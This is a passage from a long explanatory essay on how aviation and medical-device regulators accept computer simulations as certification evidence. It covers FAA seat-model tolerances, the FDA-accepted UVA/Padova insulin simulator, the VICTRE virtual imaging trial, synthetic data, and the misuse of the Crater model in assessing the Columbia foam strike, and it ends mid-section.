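The applicant first verifies the calculation. Crash simulations advance in tiny time steps, and analysts sometimes add fictitious mass to the smallest elements so that the simulation can take longer steps. The FAA recommends adding no more than 5% to the mass of critical parts.

The applicant then validates the model against the baseline seat's original dynamic tests. The FAA will not accept a model validated against another validated model. This rule would also exclude a machine-learned predictor of seat loads if its developer had checked it only against simulations. The applicant must also stay close to the tested conditions. Data from a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged seat, and a forward test cannot validate predictions for a vertical test.

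Unless the applicant and the FAA have agreed on other figures in advance, the tolerances are as follows.

| Quantity | Largest difference between model and test |
|---|---|
| Peak loads on the floor, belts, spine and thighs, where relevant | 10% |
| Deformation of critical parts | 10% |
| Head injury score | 100 units |
| Start and end of the interval used for that score | 5 milliseconds each |
| Speed at which the head strikes | 10% |
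| Shape of the curve over time | 10% |

The last comparison is needed because a model can reach the right peak by accident. In one FAA example, the simulated peak is within 0.3% of the measured one, but the curves look nothing alike. To put a number on this, let *m* be the measured curve and *c* the calculated one. Let *I*mm be the average of *m*² over the crash, *I*cc the average of *c*², and *I*mc the average of *m* × *c*. Then:

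*M* = √(*I*cc / *I*mm) − 1

*P* = (1/π) × arccos(*I*mc / √(*I*mm × *I*cc))

Combined error = √(*M*² + *P*²)

*M* is the error in size, and *P* is the error in timing and shape. If the calculated curve has exactly the right shape but is 6% too high throughout, *M* is 0.06, *P* is zero and the combined error is 6%. The combined error for the mismatched curves is 60%.

Physical tests vary as well, and the FAA allows for this with a safety margin. It assumes that head injury scores from repeated tests vary by about ±200 units, which it converts to a standard deviation of about 67. On a bell curve, 95% of results fall below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which is 110 units here. A seat that averages 890 would therefore stay under 1,000 in 95% of tests. The FAA recommends that applicants rely on predictions no higher than 890, and similar arithmetic gives a maximum predicted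 spinal load of 1,430 lb.

With this much variation, a single test is a weak check on a model's predicted score. A model that predicted the average exactly would miss the 100-unit tolerance about 13% of the time because the test came out high or low. A model that was always 100 units too low would meet it about half the time. Requiring the model to match the head's path, speed and acceleration curve as well makes a lucky pass less likely.

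If a model of the older Hybrid II dummy scored lower than the test, the applicant must subtract the shortfall from 890. The FAA requires no such deduction for the newer FAA Hybrid III dummy and gives no reason for the difference. An applicant could therefore rely on a prediction of 890 from a Hybrid III model that reads 100 units low. Real tests of that seat would average 990, and about 44% of them would exceed the limit. The FAA has corrected its advice on head injury before, when a change to its *Dynamic Evaluation of Seat Restraint Systems and Occupant Protection on Transport Airplanes* withdrew several methods of showing compliance that the agency had "issued in error".

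A model's predictions of seat breakage are harder to validate than its predictions of head injury, because a baseline seat has to pass its tests and so the data usually come from a seat that held together. The FAA warns that comparing a model only with tests in which nothing failed or bent permanently gives little confidence that it can predict failure. The agency suggests testing many small material samples and fewer, larger parts, including some tests that end in breakage.

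### A modified seat

The FAA illustrates validation with a Hybrid II dummy, wearing only a lap belt, in a front-row seat facing a foam-covered wall 25 inches away. The head injury score was 700 in the test and 650 in the simulation. The head struck the foam at 38.5 feet per second in the test and 37.7 in the simulation. The acceleration curves differed in shape by 9.8%, just inside the tolerance. Over the interval used for the score, the head's average acceleration was 12% lower in the simulation than in the test, but the FAA sets no numerical tolerance for that average. The software's developer had provided no formal evidence of verification, and the user only attested that the program was suitable.

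The FAA still treats the model as validated for this seat, dummy and type of crash. Because the simulated score was 50 units too low, the FAA accepts the model's predictions only up to 840.

Suppose an airline wants the seat one inch further from the wall. (The numbers from here on are invented.) The dummy would hit the same foam and only the distance would change, so this is one of the uses the FAA lists. Engineers change the distance in the model and rerun it with the same software version on the same type of computer. The head strikes at 38.2 feet per second and the score is 690. Because the score is below 840, the manufacturer can submit the calculation instead of a new sled test. A score of 860 would have required a test, even though the legal limit is 1,000. The manufacturer would also need new evidence for a much larger gap, because the simulated dummy had matched real ones only when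 the head travelled up to 30 inches.

The FAA's example used a rigid fixture in place of the seat, so the model cannot predict what happens to the frame. If the airline also wants the legs closer together, which puts more load on a cross tube, the manufacturer needs a second model, validated against tests of the real frame. The FAA judges the tube by its margin of safety, which is its strength divided by its load, minus one.

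| | Strength | Load | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested seat | 3,500 lb | 2,500 lb | 0.40 |
| Modified seat | 3,500 lb | 2,650 lb | 0.32 |
| Larger modification | 3,500 lb | 2,800 lb | 0.25 |

A part whose original margin was 0.5 or less may lose at most a quarter of that margin, and parts with larger margins may lose a larger share. This tube must therefore keep a margin of at least 0.30. The modified seat meets that requirement, but the larger modification doesn't, although it would leave the tube 25% stronger than necessary. For the approval run, engineers must also replace typical material strengths with pessimistic ones. Because the legs help to support the dummy from below, the manufacturer also checks the spinal load, using a model validated against the vertical test.

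The manufacturer agrees on this plan with the FAA before starting, then submits a validation and analysis report. The report states the model's purpose and compares the model with the tests. It also lists the software and hardware, the sources of the material data, the version and calibration of the simulated dummy, and every part left out of the model, with the reason. If the FAA accepts the report, the manufacturer doesn't have to crash-test the modified seat.

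### Wings and evacuations

Section 25.307, the rule on proof of structure, likewise accepts calculations of strength only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for similar structures. For simple structures with clear load paths, the FAA accepts standard engineering formulas. It considers finite-element models of complex structures reliable only once full-scale tests have validated them. Its guidance on the rule sets no numerical tolerances like those for seats, so more depends on the judgement of the applicant's and the FAA's engineers.

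Evacuation is harder to calculate because the result depends on how people behave. Under section 25.803, the manufacturer of an aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats must show that everyone on board can reach the ground within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. The demonstration must use real people unless the FAA finds that "a combination of analysis and testing" would give equivalent data. In the 1970s the FAA considered accepting analysis alone. It dropped the idea because there might not be enough data for a completely new aircraft, or for one that carried many more passengers than its predecessor.

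According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds*, authorities have accepted analysis combined with partial tests, and have sometimes given credit for earlier tests of aircraft with similar exits. The society also questions how realistic full evacuation demonstrations are. Airbus assessed the volunteers' agility before the A380 evacuation test, which was a reasonable way to prevent injuries but made the volunteers less like ordinary passengers. An analysis based on such a test would also assume unusually agile passengers.

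### Europe's draft guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed more general guidance, which covers models of wing strength, bird strikes and landings on water as well as seats. In a draft certification memorandum, *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), EASA asks applicants to address verification, validation, errors and uncertainties, extrapolation, staff expertise and record keeping. EASA examines the results that an applicant submits rather than approving the software itself, because modern programs are "deceivingly simple to use" and an inexperienced analyst can easily produce a convincing wrong answer.

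EASA wants analysts to finish their predictions before they see the validation measurements, so that they cannot adjust the model to fit. The FAA's seat circular does not require this blind comparison, and a seat maker may well have the baseline results before anyone builds the model.

The draft also covers designs partly outside the tested range, such as a heavier version of an approved aircraft. EASA suggests that an applicant could set a threshold, such as 80% of the permitted strain, above which it would run more tests. A change from metal to composite under bird strike would be well outside the range and require new data. EASA also warns about a series of changes that each seem minor, and wants applicants to examine their combined effect. In the seat procedure, validating every model against the original physical tests gives some protection against such accumulated changes.

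Certification memoranda are not binding, and EASA has not finished this one. Public consultation closed in August 2020, but EASA was still reviewing the comments in December 2025, according to its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*.

### The argument for going further

Advocates want calculation to replace many more ground and flight tests, an approach known as certification by analysis. EASA considers the name somewhat inaccurate because it suggests that testing would disappear. *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery et al., 2021), sponsored by NASA, sets out a 20-year vision for the approach. *Next Steps Towards Certification by Analysis* (Pinon Fischer and Mavris, 2022) reports that an international group has written recommended practices for using flight models to reduce flight testing, and that researchers in several countries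 are working on common aircraft shapes so that they can share what they learn about their tools. A separate group has drafted *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) for helicopters.

Simulation is attractive partly because it could save time. Flight tests for a new aircraft usually take 12 to 18 months, the journalist Keith Button reported in *Aerospace America* in 2022. Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, Rob Gregg, told him that calculation could eventually replace half of the test flights for some certification tasks. It could also cover situations too dangerous to test in flight, such as the failure of several engines.

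Flight tests can also be fatal. In 2011 a Gulfstream G650 crashed while its crew was practising take-offs on one engine for certification, and all four people on board died. Investigators concluded that the company could have learned from a simulation that its target take-off speed was unachievable. This is a good argument for running simulations before dangerous tests, but a weaker one for replacing the tests, because the aircraft's wing had stalled and aerodynamic models are least reliable in stalls.

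Juan Alonso of Stanford University, a co-author of the NASA-sponsored guide, told Button that the usual models work well when air flows smoothly over the wing. Near a stall, the flow breaks away from the surface, and these models' estimates of maximum lift can differ by 10 to 15% from those of more detailed simulations, which Alonso considers more accurate. The detailed simulations need about ten times as much computing even in level flight, and far more near a stall. His larger objection was that nobody could yet state reliably how wrong a prediction might be. He thought a regulator should want at least 99.9999% assurance that an aircraft meets a safety threshold. The seat circular's margins are meant to give 95%, but they concern an injury limit that matters only after a crash.

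Authorities have therefore accepted calculation mainly for small changes. Gregg gave the example of adding an antenna that the FAA had already approved on a related aircraft. Willem Doeland of EASA said his agency decides case by case, considering how much the design has changed and how experienced the applicant is. EASA lacks the resources to examine every program in depth. It trusts widely used software more than a company's private tools because the larger group of users is likely to have found the errors.

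These limits still applied in early 2026. The FAA amended its seat circular in November 2024, mostly to clarify it and update references. The Code of Federal Regulations still set the same conditions for evacuation tests and calculated strength.

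## Virtual patients in place of animal trials of insulin devices

In January 2008, the FDA agreed to accept tests on 300 computer-simulated patients in place of animal trials of automatic insulin systems. The simulated patients replaced only an early step, and trials in people still had to follow, whereas a validated aircraft seat model can supply the last piece of evidence before approval. In 2023, the FDA issued general guidance on how much checking a device model needs.

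### The simulated body

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that causes muscle and fat to take up glucose from the blood. About 9.5 million people had the disease in 2025, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Too little insulin lets glucose build up and damages the body over years, while too much can leave a person unconscious within hours. An artificial pancreas, or closed-loop system, consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and a control algorithm that sets the dose from the sensor's readings. A badly designed algorithm can cause the pump to deliver an overdose.

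Engineers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator to find such algorithms before anyone wore them. It contains models of the patient, the sensor and the pump, and the developer connects the algorithm to be tested. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the equations. The central pair keeps account of the glucose in two places. *G*p is the amount in the blood and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and *G*t is the amount in slower tissues such as muscle. With simplified symbols:

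d*G*p/dt = *P* + *M* − *B* − *R* − *k*₁*G*p + *k*₂*G*t

d*G*t/dt = *k*₁*G*p − *k*₂*G*t − *U*

*P* is the glucose that the liver releases, and *M* is the glucose that arrives from a meal. *B* is the glucose that the brain and red blood cells consume at a constant rate. *R* is the loss through the kidneys, which begins only when glucose is high, and *U* is the uptake that insulin controls. The terms with *k*₁ and *k*₂ describe glucose moving between the two places, so they cancel when the equations are added.

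Further formulas describe the separate terms. For the uptake:

*U* = (*V*₀ + *V*₁*X*) × *G*t / (*K* + *G*t)

d*X*/dt = *p* × (*I* − *I*b − *X*)

Because of the fraction in the first formula, uptake levels off as glucose rises. In the second, *I* is the insulin in the blood, *I*b is its resting level, and *X* is the effect of the extra insulin, which lags behind the insulin level. Suppose *p* is 0.02 per minute (an invented value). If insulin rises and stays up, 63% of the effect is present after 50 minutes. If insulin then drops abruptly to its resting level, 37% of the effect remains 50 minutes later. Insulin from a pump also takes time to reach the blood, and the sensor reading lags. An algorithm that waits for low glucose before stopping the pump may therefore act too late.

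Like a reactor code, the simulator combines balances that always hold with formulas fitted to data. The glucose balance applies to everyone, but the values of *V*₁ and *p* differ from person to person.

### Three hundred invented people

A virtual patient is a set of values for the model's 26 free parameters. The team drew these sets at random from a joint distribution, which describes which values tend to occur together, to produce 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) explains that most earlier diabetes simulators could predict only the average result of a trial. An average can hide patients who react very strongly to insulin, who are the most at risk from a faulty algorithm.

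In 2008 the team had reliable distributions only for adults without diabetes. To model adults with diabetes, it kept the variation between those people and changed the averages, for example by raising the liver's resting output of glucose. It then derived the children and adolescents from the diabetic adults in the same way, making children more sensitive to insulin and adolescents less so. The first population therefore relied partly on an educated guess about how diabetic patients differ from one another.

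The team made three comparisons with real patients. It checked that the virtual population had the same spread of correction factors, which describe how far a unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. It also reproduced glucose curves from children in a study of glucose monitors, and from adults in experiments that moderately lowered their glucose. Kovatchev and colleagues report a formal statistical test only for the sensor model, which they compared with 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. About 8.7% of the real readings and 8.6% of the simulated ones were wrong by more than 20 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). For scale, the simulator's target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dl.

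Developers can also use virtual patients for tests that would be unethical on people. In one, a pump jams at its maximum rate and empties its 300-unit reservoir, which holds more than six days' supply for the average virtual adult. Glucose falls from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who is very sensitive to insulin, but takes over two hours to fall that far in one with low sensitivity. Engineers can use such figures to decide how quickly an alarm must sound.

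### What the FDA accepted

The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing of closed-loop control. In April 2008 it allowed the team to begin a human trial, and all the evidence for the algorithm's safety and effectiveness came from simulation.

The simulator had advantages over animals, because a small group of animals cannot represent the differences between human patients, and animal trials are slow. *Diabetes Technology*, a review from 2012, reports that a simulated day takes under two seconds to compute, so the whole population takes at most ten minutes. By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used the simulator.

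Kovatchev and colleagues called it premature to say that the simulator had FDA approval, because the agency had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments. They wrote that an algorithm's good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people. Simulation can eliminate bad algorithms and explore extreme situations, but it is "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

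### What human trials corrected

Human trials of closed-loop systems soon showed that patients had low blood sugar much more often than the virtual patients did, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). The simulator therefore underestimated this risk and could miss the dangerous algorithms it was meant to catch.

Dalla Man and colleagues describe the changes in a new version of the model, which the team submitted to the FDA in 2013. The original virtual patients had an average resting glucose of about 140 mg/dl, while the target in the team's recent trials averaged around 120, so the virtual patients started about 20 mg/dl further from dangerously low glucose. The old model also did not reproduce a paradoxical effect in real patients, who respond more strongly to insulin when their glucose is already low.

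The 2008 version also omitted glucagon, a hormone that the body releases when glucose falls and that makes the liver release more glucose. This omission had the opposite effect to the previous one, so the 2008 version's low readings contained two errors that partly cancelled each other, as errors in a reactor code can.

The evidence for the corrections was modest. In 32 patients, researchers used insulin to lower glucose to 50 mg/dl. The team fitted a simple model, which included the stronger insulin response but not glucagon, to the readings above 60 mg/dl and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as the team had expected without glucagon in the model. This supports the corrections less than accurate predictions would have, since other errors could produce the same gap. The new version also screens out virtual patients with implausible bodies, which the random draws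 in the 2008 version could produce.

The FDA had accepted both versions of the simulator for a single meal only. Users could simulate several meals, but Dalla Man and colleagues warn that the results would not be realistic, because the virtual patients' parameters never changed. In real people, sensitivity to insulin varies during the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, notes that the same meal gave an identical glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Yet the 2009 paper had illustrated the simulator by comparing two algorithms over three days, with three meals a day.

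Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the simulator's domain from a single meal to a single day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. They added variation in insulin sensitivity and the rise in glucose that many patients have towards morning, and the simulated days reproduced the variation seen in clinical data. This version came ten years after the FDA first accepted the simulator. The early errors did limited harm to the case for using it because every algorithm that passed still had to be tested in people, and those trials supplied the data for the corrections.

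### Matching the checks to the risk

In 2008 the FDA had no general method for deciding whether a device model was good enough. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one, a standard called V&V 40 (for "verification and validation"), which device makers and regulators had developed together. The manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use. It then assesses the model risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider the probability of that harm as well as its severity.

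The term "model risk" is slightly misleading, because it does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong. Asked about this at an FDA webinar in January 2024, Pathmanathan explained that the decision consequence does not depend on the model, and that the manufacturer should consider only what would happen if the question were answered incorrectly.

Suppose the user of an artificial pancreas overestimates the carbohydrate in dinner by half, so the system delivers too much insulin. Will the algorithm keep the user's glucose above 50 mg/dl through the night? In one context of use, the manufacturer runs a home trial with 150 adults, some of whom overestimate the carbohydrate in their dinners, and uses the simulator to look for dangerous combinations that the trial missed. In the other, it relies on the simulator alone.

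| | Simulator and home trial | Simulator alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Real patients to compare with the model | Several, but too few for statistics | Enough for statistics |

Both columns have the same simulator and the same consequence, because a wrong answer could leave a sleeping person unconscious. Only the simulator's influence differs, and the manufacturer must do more validation when nothing else would reveal a mistake. The last row adapts the standard's scale for the number of samples in a laboratory test, which runs from one sample, through several, to a statistically relevant number. The manufacturer would set similar scales for other aspects of the validation, such as whether the real patients had also overestimated their dinners. If the risk falls between two levels, Pathmanathan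 suggests choosing the higher one by default, though the manufacturer may argue for less.

The same scoring helps explain the 2008 decision. The simulator's influence was high because no animal tests accompanied it. But the decision was only whether volunteers could try the algorithm in a supervised trial, where staff could promptly treat low blood sugar. The same evidence would have looked weak if the decision had been whether patients could use the algorithm alone at home.

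Unlike the FAA's seat circular, V&V 40 sets no numerical tolerances. It sets out how rigorously a manufacturer should look for errors, but the manufacturer has to argue for what size of error is acceptable. At the webinar, the FDA's Brent Craven said the standard gives no way to calculate a final credibility score and the outcome is often a matter of justification. This flexibility suits a field that includes both hip implants and insulin pumps, but two reviewers could reasonably reach different decisions on the same file.

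### The FDA's 2023 guidance

The FDA based its November 2023 guidance on V&V 40, a standard that assumes a manufacturer can validate a model with controlled laboratory tests. This is possible for the strength of a metal implant but not for a patient's metabolism, so the FDA recognises eight categories of evidence in the guidance. The insulin simulator examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.

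| Category | What it could be for the insulin simulator |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Tests showing that the software solves the equations correctly |
| 2. Model calibration | How well the equations fit the people whose data set the parameters |
| 3. Bench test validation | Simulated pump delivery compared with a real pump in a laboratory |
| 4. In vivo validation | One patient's predicted glucose curve compared with the measured one |
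| 5. Population-based validation | The spread of correction factors in virtual and real patients |
| 6. Emergent behaviour | A realistic effect that nobody built in, such as low glucose hours after a meal |
| 7. Plausibility | Physiological reasons for the chosen equations |
| 8. Checks under the conditions of use | Numerical error and uncertainty in the runs that the manufacturer submits |

According to Pathmanathan, the FDA recommends that every submission include code verification, an estimate of the numerical error, and some evidence that the model reproduces real behaviour. That evidence usually comes from validation. Calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility may also contribute, but they are weaker evidence. A model with 26 adjustable parameters can fit a glucose curve while misrepresenting the physiology, and plausible equations can still omit glucagon.

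The guidance divides the work into nine steps. The manufacturer defines the question, the context of use and the risk, then plans the evidence and explains why it should be enough. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer ask for its opinion at this point, before paying for the tests. The manufacturer then carries out the plan, judges whether the results are adequate and writes a separate report on the model's credibility. If it missed one of its goals, it may argue that the results are still sufficient.

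A model could in theory be the only evidence for a device in the highest risk class. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of FDA reviewers, told the webinar that this would be "a hard road to travel", because influence and consequence would both be near their maximum. He thought a mix of clinical and simulated data was more realistic.

### Why learned models fall outside it

The FDA guidance covers only first-principles models, so it excludes a stand-alone neural network that predicts glucose, even if the network predicts better than the UVA/Padova equations. The guidance does cover those equations, although their parameters also come from data.

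Despite the exclusion, a manufacturer may submit a learned prediction as scientific evidence. The guidance is not binding, and the Federal Register notice announcing it, which lists Pathmanathan as the contact, allows any alternative approach that satisfies the law. But there is no agreed list of the evidence that should accompany a learned prediction, so the manufacturer has to negotiate one with the reviewers and cannot know beforehand what they will ask for.

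For hybrid models, Pathmanathan recommended separating the physics-based and learned parts as far as possible. The manufacturer would apply the guidance to the physics-based part and use the FDA's other resources for the learned part, preferably after an early meeting. This works well enough for a learned sensor model connected to a mechanistic patient model. But the two parts can each pass their own tests and still fail together, for instance if the patient model produces glucose curves unlike any in the sensor model's training data. A hybrid device model, like a reactor code, therefore needs integral tests, which test the parts together.

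Device makers had objected to sorting models by type. In comments on the draft reported by RAPS, their trade association AdvaMed asked the FDA to consider a model's context instead, and to give guidance on submissions that combine several models. Considering context was a reasonable request, since model influence and decision consequence do not depend on how the model was built. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, the FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug submissions scores risk from the same two factors. Evidence is harder to carry over to a neural network, which has no governing equations whose plausibility an expert could defend, so developers would have to rely more on validation.

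In a second presentation in January 2024, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, Pathmanathan (2024) listed further help that the FDA was preparing or considering for manufacturers, including a mock submission and detailed examples. He also saw a need for more prescriptive standards for particular kinds of device.

### A virtual trial of breast imaging

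Virtual patients can also stand in for the people in a clinical trial. In a project called VICTRE, FDA scientists used them to compare ordinary digital mammography, which gives a flat image, with digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional one. A human trial of the two is awkward because it exposes healthy women to extra radiation.

The team generated 2,986 virtual women by placing anatomical structures at random inside a breast-shaped volume and compressing it until it was 3.5 to 6 centimetres thick, as an X-ray machine would. It gave some of the breasts a digital lesion, either a cluster of tiny calcium deposits or a mass with spiky edges. A physics-based program then traced X-rays through each breast to produce both kinds of image, and a mathematical "reader" replaced the radiologist.

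In a virtual trial reported in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) found that tomosynthesis made lesions easier to detect for every breast size and both types of lesion. This agreed with an earlier trial in which radiologists read images from more than 400 women who had both examinations. Badano and colleagues concluded that virtual trials can in some cases be viable evidence for regulators.

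The agreement is encouraging, but VICTRE did not predict the human results in advance, because they already existed. The reader's task was also artificial. *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains that the reader knew the lesion's shape and location, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole image for something of unknown shape. This simplification may matter little when comparing which machine gives clearer images, because both machines benefit from it, but it would matter a great deal when estimating how many cancers a clinic would miss.

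No regulatory decision depended on VICTRE, because the FDA had already approved tomosynthesis in 2011. According to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, a trial comparing the two technologies in more than 100,000 patients was still under way. A simulation of image quality cannot show whether women screened with one machine live longer than those screened with the other.

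### AI-generated synthetic data

The VICTRE scientists wrote down rules for anatomy and the behaviour of X-rays. A generative AI model can instead learn patterns from real mammograms and produce new ones that resemble them. Edward Margerrison, director of the FDA's Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories, told an agency conference that synthetic data could increase the quantity and quality of datasets. Citeline's *Synthetic Data Has A Future As A Regulatory Science Tool* reports that he also saw a possible place for synthetic data in the office's catalogue of tools, which manufacturers can use where no standard exists.

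Generating more images does not necessarily add evidence. Suppose a diagnostic program is tested on real mammograms from 100 women with cancer and detects 90 of the cancers. The usual formula gives its detection rate an uncertainty of about ±6 percentage points. The manufacturer then trains a generator on those 100 images and produces 9,900 more, and the program detects 90% of the cancers in those too. The formula now gives ±0.6 points, but the evidence still comes from 100 women. If none of them had a rare kind of tumour, the generator is unlikely to generate it correctly, whereas VICTRE's X-ray physics also applies to tumours that nobody has scanned.

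Synthetic images are more useful for training a program, or for finding conditions in which it fails, because the manufacturer can then measure its performance on real patients. To count synthetic images in that final measurement, the manufacturer has to show that results on them match results on real images that were not used to train the generator.

By late 2026 the FDA had not settled whether synthetic patients can count towards a device's approval. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what to submit about devices that contain AI, which Chen (2026) still described as a draft in May 2026. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the paper's definition, which covers models that imitate their input data to generate "derived synthetic content". The paper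 concerns products that generate such content for doctors or patients, and does not deal with manufacturers who generate it as evidence. It contains 26 questions and proposes no change of policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), and the comment period closed on 19 October. A manufacturer that wants to use synthetic patients as evidence therefore has to justify them for its own device, and would be wise to ask the FDA before generating them.

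## The Columbia foam strike: a fitted model used outside its data

In January 2003, NASA engineers and contractors used formulas fitted to small impact tests to judge whether a large piece of foam had fatally damaged the space shuttle Columbia. They concluded that it had not. NASA had no second check like the human trials that could catch the insulin simulator's errors. On 1 February, the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

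The foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January. Air resistance slowed it almost at once, and the left wing hit it at about 545 mph, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Distant cameras filmed the strike but did not show exactly where the foam hit or what it did to the wing. Insulating tiles covered the wing's underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard but brittle material, covered its leading edge. A hole in either could let superheated air reach the aluminium structure during re-entry.

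### The Crater formula

To estimate the damage to the tiles, engineers used a model called Crater. It began in 1966 as an equation for the pits that tiny meteoroids make in spacecraft, and engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. With slightly simplified symbols, it gives the depth of the damage, *p*, as:

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *r*^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) × *R*^(1/6))

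*L*, *d* and *r* are the length, diameter and density of the projectile. *S* and *R* are the strength and density of the tile. *V* is the part of the projectile's speed directed straight into the tile, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating. The formula's form makes physical sense, since bigger, denser and faster objects dig deeper, but engineers set the constant 0.0195 from experiments.

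Those experiments used projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches, about the size of a small matchbox, fired at single tiles. Nobody tested larger ones because nobody believed debris that large could hit the shuttle. Within the tested range, Crater usually predicted deeper damage than the tests produced, so engineers called it "conservative". They normally used it to assess small debris, mostly ice from the tank, on launch day.

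Accounts of the Columbia foam strike put the foam at either 400 or 640 times the volume of the largest test piece, depending on which size estimate they use. The best estimate, both during the flight and after the investigation, was 1,200 cubic inches, which gives 400 times. The largest estimate during the flight was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which gives 640 times.

The mismatch was much less obvious in the formula's own inputs. The Board lists the ranges over which engineers considered Crater applicable:

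| Input | Applicable range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (lb per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

Only the diameter is out of range, and only by a factor of three. The ranges also allow projectiles much larger than any tested. A cylinder 2 inches across and 40 inches long would fit all four rows, but its volume would be about 126 cubic inches, 42 times the largest tested. An application domain that sets a separate range for each input can therefore include combinations that nobody has tried.

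Size also affects the formula through *V*₀, the speed needed to break the tile's coating. According to a briefing slide from the flight, headed *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*, *V*₀ is about 200 feet per second for a 3-cubic-inch piece and varies with the projectile's size. Nobody had measured it for a piece of 1,200 cubic inches. Suppose the foam arrived at 750 feet per second and 20 degrees to the surface, so that about 257 feet per second was directed into the tile. If *V*₀ is 200, the excess is 57. If a much larger piece needs only 100 (an invented figure), the excess is 157 and the predicted depth nearly doubles.

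### Why the engineers discounted the result

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath. The NASA and contractor engineers assessing the strike did not believe this because Crater had overpredicted the damage in its calibration tests and did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They judged that the damage would stop at that layer.

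The second reason was physically sensible, but no test had shown that the layer would stop such a large object. The first assumed that Crater would still overpredict at 400 times the tested volume, which the tests could not support. If projectiles have the same shape and speed, and *V*₀ stays fixed, Crater's predicted depth grows in proportion to the projectile's width. Suppose the true depth grows slightly faster, as the width to the power 1.3. (This exponent and the depths below are invented.) A projectile of the same shape with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as wide.

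| Width compared with largest test piece | Predicted depth | True depth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.150 in | 0.081 in | 85% too deep |
| 1 | 0.300 in | 0.200 in | 50% too deep |
| 7.4 | 2.22 in | 2.70 in | 18% too shallow |

In this example the model overestimates the depth in every test but dangerously underestimates it for the large piece. A careful analyst might notice that the margin shrinks as the projectiles get bigger, but ordinary scatter between tests could easily hide the trend. The true depth could also grow more slowly than the formula assumes, in which case Crater would overestimate it even more for large pieces. An analyst cannot tell which is right from small projectiles alone.

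Crater's past errors had tended to overstate the damage, but nothing in the model ensured that later errors would too. The 1974 reactor rules, by contrast, built known exaggerations into the calculation, and these apply whatever the size of the break.

Crater had a reputation for overestimating damage, so when it predicted deep damage, the engineers assumed that the real damage would be shallower. A prediction of shallow damage would presumably have reassured them for the same reason. Hardly any result from the model could therefore have led them to act.

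The engineers were probably right about the tiles. After the accident, investigators fired foam at a tile-covered landing gear door and saw insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. But the engineers had no such test during the flight, and similar reasoning failed on the leading edge.

### The estimate for the leading edge

For the carbon panels, analysts used a separate formula resembling Crater. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 by firing ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long at the panels. It was meant to help designers decide how thick the panels had to be to withstand ice, then considered the only realistic threat to them. The analysts used it to assess damage in flight from foam, so both the projectile and the context of use had changed.

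The formula predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. Analysts had also calculated where the foam might have hit, and only one of their scenarios put it on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Taken at face value, the formula predicted penetration in that scenario. The engineers concluded that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees because it is less dense than ice. The Board describes this as a qualitative extrapolation combined with engineering judgement. Some of the engineers were uncomfortable with it, but nobody did another analysis of the panels.

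The argument from density did not account for size. One of the 1984 ice cylinders would have weighed about 34 grams, while the foam weighed about 760 grams, or 22 times as much. Density alone does not determine the damage, and neither does weight, because soft foam spreads its force over a larger area than hard ice does. A simple formula may also have been unsuitable for these panels. In *Impact Modeling*, an analysis done for the investigation, Walker (2003) found that the panels' shape and the way they deform did not yield a simple theory of damage like the one for tiles.

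### The test of July 2003

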